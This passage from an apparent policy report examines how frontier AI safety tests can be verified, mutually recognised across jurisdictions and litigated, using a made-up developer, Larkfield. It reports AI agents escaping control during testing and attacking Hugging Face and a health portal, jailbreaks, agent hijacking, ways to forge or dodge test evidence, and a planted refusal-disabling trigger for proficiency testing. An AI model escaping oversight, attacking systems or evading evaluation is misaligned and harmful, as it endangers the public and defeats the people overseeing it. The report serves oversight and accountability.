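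At that speed, Larkfield's cyber test would be impractical, because one machine would need more than eight years to run fifty tasks that each used their full 10 million tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. In 2025, however, they reported that such processors could not work together on a single protected model, so the model had to fit on one processor.

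Their software can also quantise a large model inside the sealed area and certify that the smaller copy came from it. The developer could then test the copy and deploy the original. This is risky for safety tests, because the copy may be less capable. In their experiment, the quantised model got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right and the full-precision one got 58.9%. A quantised copy of Larkfield's model might fall below a danger threshold that the original would cross.

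Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, and an attacker who breaks the hardware's security can forge the evidence. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys used to sign attestations, even on up-to-date machines. The attack requires physical access, which a dishonest developer may have because it owns the servers, so an independent data centre would be safer.

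Even perfect hardware certifies only what is inside the sealed area. If Larkfield's filters run on another server, the signed statement does not cover them. The hardware also cannot fix a bad test. Larkfield's small token budget would still produce a misleading score, even with a valid signature.

### Proving the result mathematically

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a hardware maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used.

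Tobin South and colleagues described a method in 2024 in which the developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. The developer then runs the test, creates a proof that a model with those weights produced each answer, and combines the proofs into a statement about the overall score. Anyone can check the statement without seeing the weights. A customer could later ask for a proof that an answer came from the same model.

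A proof is quick to check but slow to create. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo reported that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 test questions would take more than ten days. Frontier models are far larger, and a hacking task that runs to millions of tokens would need many proofs.

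A correct proof is very hard to forge, so a dishonest developer would more likely work around it. It could supply proofs for the test answers and then serve customers a different model without proofs. It could also leave its filters and harness out of the calculation being proved. An honest developer faces a smaller problem. Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so the model it proves is a slightly rounded copy of the one it normally runs.

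For frontier models in 2026, the practical choice is probably to combine cheaper methods. An outside assessor could hash the weights on the developer's own servers, make unannounced repeat visits and compare the model's answers between visits. These checks would not stop a developer determined to deceive, but they would catch the much more common mistake of testing one version and releasing another.

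### Which changes need a new test?

Developers change their products constantly, so they can't repeat every test after every change. The EU's Code of Practice focuses on changes that materially undermine the developer's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Its examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model is in use, and a serious incident. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete a new risk assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

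California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers set their own test for what counts as substantial and must explain it in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, covers new frontier models and unexpectedly large gains from smaller updates. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers train it further, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. An older version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required a new assessment when a model had improved as much as it normally would from a fourfold increase in computing power, or when six months of improvements had accumulated.

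Numerical thresholds are easier to enforce, but they would miss some of the changes that matter most. Daybreak Blue greatly raised the share of exploit requests that Astra completed, through a change in access. Further training can also remove a safeguard with relatively little computing power. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training.

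A broad standard like the Code's covers such cases, but it lets a developer decide whether its own change is material while it has a release date to meet. A better rule would require a short, fixed set of tests after every change to the weights, filters or tools, and a full assessment if any score moved by more than an agreed amount. Urgent repairs would need an exception. If someone finds a way around Larkfield's cyber filter, Larkfield should fix it that day and test afterwards.

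Under any of these approaches, Larkfield should have considered whether the model needed a new cyber test after its two extra months of training. The British harness is harder to deal with because it doesn't change the model or its filters, so every hash would still match. The Code might require a new assessment once Larkfield Inc. knew about the harness, but someone at Larkfield UK would have to report it first.

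## Will one jurisdiction accept verification done for another?

No authority has to accept a safety test of a frontier model just because another country's authority accepted it. But a developer can often use the same results in several places. Laws in three American states also have clauses that could let a developer comply with them by meeting a federal standard.

### Reuse, equivalence and mutual recognition

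Reuse means putting the same evidence into several filings. Larkfield, the made-up developer, can describe one cyber test in both its Californian transparency report and its European Model Report without anyone's permission, and each authority then judges the test by its own rules.

An equivalence clause in one law treats compliance with another law as sufficient. California, New York and Illinois have such clauses for federal standards, but Congress has passed no frontier AI law to which they could apply.

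Under mutual recognition, governments agree in advance to accept test results or certificates from each other's assessors. No such agreement covers frontier models. Governments are cautious about these agreements because an authority may have to accept a certificate it would not have issued itself. Without an agreement, it can reject a test done for another jurisdiction.

### One report for three states

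Reusing verification works well among the three states because their laws are similar. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the laws as arguably an emerging national standard, and notes that anyone in the country can read a disclosure that one state requires.

A developer can write one set of documents to meet the strictest version of each rule. California requires large developers to describe how they approach a list of safety topics, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics. Illinois requires large developers to provide risk summaries in a machine-readable format. All three states let a developer publish its transparency report as part of a longer document, such as a system card.

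The same approach works for reporting incidents. California normally allows 15 days after discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If Larkfield reaches that point at noon on Monday, a report sent to all three states by noon on Thursday meets every deadline. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours in each state.

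The three laws may not stay this similar. New York's governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. They give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could add reporting requirements that California lacks.

### When a state accepts federal compliance

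California, New York and Illinois do not accept compliance with another state's law, or with the EU's Code of Practice, as a substitute for compliance with their own laws. Their equivalence clauses cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents that a state agency has designated (California Legislature; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*).

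| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a qualifying federal standard? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes |
| State duties that federal compliance can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Must the federal standard require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the developer still send reports to the state? | No | Yes, copies of its federal incident reports | No |

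In all three states, the federal standard must be intended to address catastrophic risk and must require incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal deadline of ten days would be stricter than California's but would probably fall short of the reporting requirement in New York and Illinois.

The Illinois clause offers the most but is the hardest to use. To qualify, a federal standard must require audits of a large developer's risk assessments and of its incident reporting. Read literally, this requirement goes further than Illinois's own audit, which does not cover incident reporting. The agency must designate a qualifying federal standard, but it cannot do so until one exists.

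A developer must declare to the state that it intends to use an equivalence clause, and it breaks state law if it then fails to meet the federal standard. Guidance documents can qualify as that standard, so a developer that relies on one could make voluntary federal advice binding on itself. The law firm Akerman points out that the Illinois attorney general might then enforce federal requirements that the federal government had decided not to enforce. But the penalty section of the Illinois law does not list this violation separately, so the size of any fine is unclear.

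Federal policy has moved a little towards something the states could accept. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A voluntary review would not be enough by itself to qualify in Illinois, but Latham & Watkins suggests that a later federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments might.

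### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could make the equivalence clauses irrelevant by overriding the state laws, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then tried other methods. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader to oppose a frontier AI bill it called "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

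In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. None of these measures is a statute, and the three frontier laws still stand. A court might strike one down for burdening trade between states, but Akerman thinks the Illinois law is well placed to survive that challenge because it treats companies from every state alike.

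The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would block new state obligations on risk transparency, incident reporting and audits. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, who has not agreed to the changes.

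It may be hard to decide which law protects people more. Illinois would require an annual audit of a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. The federal FRONTIER Act as introduced would not, because the developer's spending falls short of $1 billion. For the largest developers, however, the federal bill goes further than Illinois by requiring an outsider to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. If both laws applied, Illinois could still spare a developer from two similar audits by designating the federal standard under its equivalence clause.

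Companies would prefer one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent requirements weigh most on smaller businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is reasonable for AI law in general but applies less to frontier rules, because their heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he accepts that catastrophic risks are a federal matter, so he and Schruers disagree less about frontier models than about AI in general.

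### Does the EU accept evidence made abroad?

A developer can use evidence from outside the EU to meet the Code of Practice. The Code sets conditions for an evaluator's independence, skill and security, but it does not require the evaluator to be European or to run the test in Europe. Larkfield could hire an American firm, test the model in California and put the results in its Model Report.

Evidence gathered for American law may not cover everything the Code requires. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model helping with weapons, evading control, or committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The Code also requires an assessment of harmful manipulation, and its cyber category includes attacks led by people. A developer could therefore need a study of how much its model helps a human hacker to meet the Code, even if California law doesn't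 call for one.

The European Commission can also run its own tests. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model through its interface or by other technical means, including source code. These powers took effect in August 2026.

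Larkfield could not refuse access on the grounds that a foreign institute had already tested the model. The maximum fine for refusing is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Good foreign evidence could still make an evaluation less likely. If it gives the AI Office the information it needs to assess compliance, the office loses one of its two grounds for running its own test.

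Article 39 of the AI Act provides for mutual recognition, but only for another part of the Act. An assessment body from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Notified bodies certify some high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models, so an American laboratory could not use Article 39 to approve Larkfield's model even if the United States and the EU signed an agreement. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including the United States and Japan, but they cover only listed products, and frontier models are not listed.

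### Government testers

Governments have set up testing institutes much faster than they have agreed on rules for accepting test results. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in 2025. Both test unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with developers.

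In September 2025 OpenAI described what the two institutes had found in its products. CAISI discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The institutes were looking for different problems, so a clean result from one would have been a poor substitute for testing by the other.

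CAISI also tests foreign models whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese authorities would be unlikely to accept CAISI's verdict on a Chinese company, because its remit includes promoting American leadership in AI. But another laboratory could download the model and repeat the test, and that is a better reason to believe the result than CAISI's reputation.

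None of these tests counts as legal approval. When the American and British institutes published their tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, they warned readers not to treat the findings as a sign that the model was safe or ready for release. The EU's AI Office, though a regulator, does not approve models before they go on sale. Larkfield could cite an institute's test as evidence in any of these places, but it would still have to meet its duties under each law.

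### The same model, with different results

Authorities should be careful about accepting another institute's score, because institutes may test the same model with different exercises. The two institutes that tested o1 before its release each used their own cyber exercises.

| | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, some public and some private |
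| Tasks covered by the reported score | All 40 | Those at "apprentice" level |
| Solved by o1 | 45% | 36% |
| Solved by the best older model tested | 35% | 46% |

O1 scored ten percentage points higher than the best older model in the American test and ten points lower in the British one. A regulator that asked whether o1 was more dangerous than earlier models would have got opposite answers. The institutes used different tasks and set them up differently, so their results may have conflicted without either institute making a mistake. Before relying on either score, a regulator would need to know that the results conflicted and how the tests differed.

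An international network of institutes has tried to make such tests easier to compare. Its first members, in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began with a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean specialists tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text.

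In early 2025, Singapore's institute led the second joint exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model judged the answers.

Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The language model used as a judge was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so an institute that relied on automatic scoring could mistake the judge's error for a difference in safeguards between languages. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human judges and translations that fit the local culture. If Larkfield tested its cyber filters only in English, a Kenyan regulator would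 have good reason to ask for another test in Kiswahili.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the cyber tests. The participants focused on how to run such tests, not on ranking the models. This was sensible because two institutes that gave the same agent different tools or token budgets could report very different scores without either making a mistake.

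The network changed its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. It has produced shared methods, but its members have not agreed to accept one another's results for legal purposes.

### China and South Korea

China's requirements are closer to approval. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the national internet regulator have others take technical measures against it, which can include blocking.

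A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 lets the provider do the assessment itself or hire an outside organisation. It also required any provider that built on someone else's model to choose one already registered with the regulator. One of the tests draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover political content as well as discrimination, privacy and other harms. Larkfield's cyber test would therefore be of little use in China, even if the regulator trusted the contractor.

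South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the European and American laws more closely. Article 32 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and to submit the results to the science ministry. Companies may reuse foreign evidence in that submission, but the law does not treat compliance abroad as sufficient.

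Under Article 36, a large foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative. One of the thresholds is annual revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, which Larkfield would easily exceed. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry, but the law does not require it to test the model. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the company as having broken them.

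### Obstacles to wider acceptance

Different thresholds limit how much evidence there is to reuse. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations comes under the EU's rules on systemic risk but not under the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois, so its developer may have no American safety report to give EU regulators. The laws also cover different risks, so a regulator could fully trust a foreign assessor and still find that nobody had tested for the risks its own law covers.

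Secrecy makes the existing evidence harder to check. If the British institute keeps its hacking tasks secret, a foreign regulator sees the score but not the tasks, and has to trust the institute's judgement about whether the test was hard enough.

Some evidence may also be illegal to send. A biological test might contain classified information, and the Code of Practice lets a signatory redact its Model Report when a national security law requires it. American export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the episode shows that an arrangement for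 testing abroad could quickly become unlawful.

Larkfield could avoid some of these problems by letting foreign assessors work on its premises or test the model through a controlled interface. Neither method helps when the test questions are classified, because other governments would still have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check.

### How other industries solved similar problems

Under a 1981 arrangement, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD has estimated that the arrangement saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, mainly by avoiding repeated tests.

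This is the best model to follow for frontier AI in the near term, because governments disagree about acceptable risk more than about the value of good evidence. The EU could accept an American test as valid data and still require stronger safeguards. But chemists already had agreed test methods to write into the arrangement, while the o1 tests gave opposite rankings. AI institutes would first have to agree on how to choose tasks, set budgets and record test conditions.

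They would also need to know which laboratories are competent. In other fields, national accreditation bodies check laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for skill, impartiality and reliable methods. These bodies also inspect one another, and on that basis bodies from 28 economies agreed in 2000 to recognise the laboratories each had accredited. A regulator can therefore trust a laboratory it has never visited, although accreditation does not oblige the regulator to approve the product.

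American and European drug regulators signed an agreement in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but the American regulator had to satisfy itself about the inspectors in each EU country and did not finish until 2019. Secrecy was also a problem, so in 2017 the two sides signed a commitment that let the Americans share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. AI regulators could similarly agree to share full test records instead of redacted summaries.

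The electrical safety part of the same 1998 agreement failed. America's workplace safety agency insisted on using its own procedure to approve European laboratories, and the EU eventually suspended that part. A treaty between governments was not enough because the agency that had to rely on the laboratories had not accepted the arrangement.

The closest precedent for secret AI tests is in information security. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. Since 2014, automatic recognition has generally stopped at the second of seven levels of scrutiny, unless the countries have agreed on a detailed specification for that type of product. A country may also reject a certificate if the product will protect classified information. Governments would probably treat AI audits similarly,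 accepting a foreign AAL-1 audit of one system long before they accepted a finding that depended on secret evidence.

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, where an organiser sends each one the same sample and compares their results. The AI institutes could do this with a model in which the organiser has hidden faults, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals. The organiser would then know the right answers, unlike in the o1 tests, where nobody could say which ranking was correct. Regulators could accept an institute's findings on the kinds of fault it had shown it could find, and ask for a second test for the others.

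## Who answers when delegated verification fails?

When a safety check goes wrong, the developer usually answers for it first. Frontier AI laws penalise the developer, and anyone the model harms will probably sue the developer too. The contractor and the auditor answer mainly to the company that hired them. Outsiders can sometimes sue the contractor or the auditor, but courts in different countries have disagreed about when.

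### One faulty test

Suppose Larkfield, the made-up AI group, orders a better cyber test than its last one. The contractor tests the right checkpoint with a large token budget, and the model solves seventeen of the fifty hacking tasks. But the contractor's scoring script has a bug and counts only nine. Larkfield's safety framework requires stricter cyber filters for any model that reaches the danger threshold of fifteen.

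Larkfield UK, whose job is to check the contractor's work, accepts the score of nine without opening the logs, although the group's previous, weaker model scored twelve on the same tasks. The auditor writes that the model "passed an external cyber test". Larkfield Inc. relies on both and releases the model without the stricter filters. A criminal gang then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers lasting injuries because her treatment is delayed.

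| Party | Who can demand an explanation | Who can punish it | Who can sue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Inc. | The European AI Office, state agencies and attorneys general | The European Commission and attorneys general | The patient, the hospital and Larkfield's customers |
| Larkfield UK | Its parent, and courts | Its parent | Possibly the patient |
| Contractor | Larkfield Inc., and investigators with a subpoena | Larkfield Inc., by ending the contract | Larkfield Inc., possibly the patient |
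| Auditor | Larkfield Inc., and investigators with a subpoena | A professional body, if it belongs to one | Larkfield Inc., rarely anyone else |

Investigators can question more of these parties than they can punish. A state attorney general investigating Larkfield can normally subpoena the contractor's logs and the auditor's working papers. Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a narrower power to demand information from the provider. The Commission would have to get the logs through Larkfield Inc., which may never have received a copy.

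### Penalties under the frontier laws

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Providers |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Large frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | Large frontier developers |
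| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | Large frontier developers |

None of these penalties applies to an evaluation contractor or an auditor. New York and Illinois also charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Both states expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California's act has no such bar, but only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

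The European maximum is far higher for a big company. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice.

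Larkfield Inc. might escape a penalty in all three states. The state acts punish a developer that breaks its own framework, and Larkfield's framework required stricter filters only for a model that scored fifteen. Its lawyers would say that it applied the framework honestly to the score it had, and that its public claim about the test was wrong but made in good faith. The attorney general would have a stronger case if the framework had promised that somebody would check the raw logs.

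The state laws also concern much larger disasters. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three define catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An attack on one hospital may fall well below these thresholds, though the same weakness could make a larger attack possible.

Larkfield Inc. faces more legal risk in the EU. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and a test with a broken scoring script hardly meets that standard. The Commission would then ask whether Larkfield was negligent in not noticing that a stronger model had scored lower than its predecessor.

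### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

An attorney general can also use older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks that AI models carried out on their own. The defendants are OpenAI's operating company, the OpenAI Foundation, and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders for parties the state may add later.

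The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that its safeguards were too weak to contain them.

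The second claim is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to opioid marketing.

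OpenAI and its outside investigators have confirmed that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The state also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. It further alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief" and has yet to prove them.

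The complaint's most quoted figure comes from its claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Those 80 are cases OpenAI reported, as the International Business Times UK points out, and nobody has confirmed that each was a cyberattack.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes a spokesperson who listed the company's response to the attack: a technical report, an independent report it commissioned, notices to the affected organisations and stronger safeguards. OpenAI also denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe,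 according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state points to an Australian government health portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June. By 17 November no court had ruled on either claim.

The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, repayment of people's losses, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 violations, but courts may count each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

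Even if the penalties are small, the suit could produce information. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the pre-trial exchange of evidence might give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

OpenAI ran the July test itself, so it can't blame a contractor. A second complaint, which covers incidents at several companies, is closer to Larkfield's situation. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. It doesn't name the testing firm Irregular, although Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had incidents in Irregular's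 test environments.

Unlike the attorney general, private claimants such as non-profits must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time and other resources to counter an unfair practice. Private claimants can win an injunction and repayment but not damages, so the injured patient would need a different kind of claim.

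### When a client answers for its contractor

A company is ordinarily not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, because it doesn't control how the contractor works and the contractor can buy its own insurance. This rule would help Larkfield Inc. against a claim that blamed it only for the contractor's bug, but Larkfield is still liable for its own negligence.

The patient's lawyers would therefore start with Larkfield Inc.'s decision to release a model that can hack, relying on a score that nobody had checked against the logs. Courts often hesitate to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime unless the company could have foreseen it. Larkfield would struggle to call this crime unforeseeable, because it had paid for a test of this danger.

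The patient would also have to prove that a correct test would have prevented her injury. Larkfield's framework helps her case because a score of seventeen would have triggered the stricter filters, but her lawyers would still need evidence that those filters would have stopped the gang. Larkfield might reply that the gang would have used another company's model instead.

A client can be liable for hiring a contractor carelessly. If Larkfield chose a firm that had never run a cyber test, or ignored complaints about its earlier work, the patient could sue over that choice. She would probably lose if the firm was experienced and well regarded. Even competent contractors make mistakes, and a client that chose well is not liable on this ground for the harm those mistakes cause.

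A client with a non-delegable duty is liable for its contractor's negligence even if it chose a good contractor and supervised it properly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed three months after a mechanic had overhauled them. The driver had done nothing wrong, but the law required her to keep her brakes in good order, and the California Supreme Court held her liable for the mechanic's negligence.

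Larkfield's duty is less clear than the driver's. Vehicle law specified how her brakes had to perform, while California's AI law mostly requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A court might find a more specific duty in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but the Act gives injured people no express right to damages.

English courts usually look for an existing relationship before they find a non-delegable duty. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a council could be liable for a contractor's negligence after a ten-year-old suffered a severe brain injury at a school swimming lesson. The school had taken the child into its care, and she had no say in who taught her. The patient in Larkfield's case had never dealt with Larkfield, so an English court would probably not find a non-delegable duty of this kind.

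American courts also make an exception for work that is unusually dangerous in itself. A developer that has a contractor run a hacking model with reduced safeguards is arguably paying for such work, so the exception could matter if a model escapes during a test, as several did in 2026. The exception is less useful when the test harms nobody and the danger comes from relying on the result.

### When a parent answers for a subsidiary

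A parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's conduct just because it owns the subsidiary. Under *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a US Supreme Court pollution case, claimants have two main ways to hold the parent liable. They can show that the parent itself ran the activity that caused the harm, or that it abused the corporate structure so badly that a court should ignore the legal separation between the two companies.

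English courts consider how far the parent company involved itself in the subsidiary's operations. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held a parent liable to a subsidiary's former employee who had developed asbestosis, partly because the parent knew more about the risk and had a say in the subsidiary's safety policy. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue a British parent over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The court said a parent could owe a duty of care if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it didn't do so. The companies later settled without admitting liability.

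These rules give a cautious parent some reason to stay out of its subsidiaries' safety work. A frontier developer gains little by staying out, because the AI laws already put the duty on the developer itself. Larkfield Inc. trained the model and decided to release it, so the patient can sue Larkfield Inc. without proving that it is responsible for Larkfield UK. She would need the parent-company rules if the developer were a thinly funded subsidiary and its holding company had the money.

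California may have to make an argument like this against the OpenAI Foundation. The complaint's introduction calls all the defendants "OpenAI" without separating the foundation's actions from the company's. The foundation will probably reply that it didn't run the tests. The state could point out that the foundation's safety committee has the power to halt a release.

New EU product liability rules offer another route to compensation for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover software and let individuals claim without proving negligence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the importer or the authorised representative, and Larkfield Ireland might well be both. The patient would still have to show that a model that helps criminals is legally defective. The hospital could not use these rules because only individuals can claim. Neither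 the contractor nor the auditor is a manufacturer, so the rules would not apply to them.

### Suing the contractor or the auditor

American courts can let a third party sue a firm that did safety work badly for a client. They usually require that the firm should have known its work protected other people, and that someone suffered physical harm because the client relied on that work. Larkfield's contractor seems to meet these conditions. It knew that a cyber test is meant to keep a dangerous model from the public, and Larkfield skipped the filters because of the test score.

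The hospital would find it harder to recover its lost income and repair costs. Courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial losses, because one mistake can cost many people money. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors sued an accounting firm that had approved a computer company's accounts shortly before the company collapsed. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can sue over a careless false statement if the auditor meant to influence them, and a wider group can sue over fraud.

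The same rule could protect an AI auditor, but its defense might be weaker against the patient. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had endorsed the shoes with its seal. Larkfield's auditor made a similar endorsement when it wrote that the model had "passed an external cyber test". The auditor's lawyers would reply that the patient had never read the report and that the audit covered paperwork, not hacking.

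### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) case was a long test of whether injured people in Europe can hold a certifier liable. PIP, a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, was the notified body that certified PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records.

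French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had its implants. With the manufacturer gone, many sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

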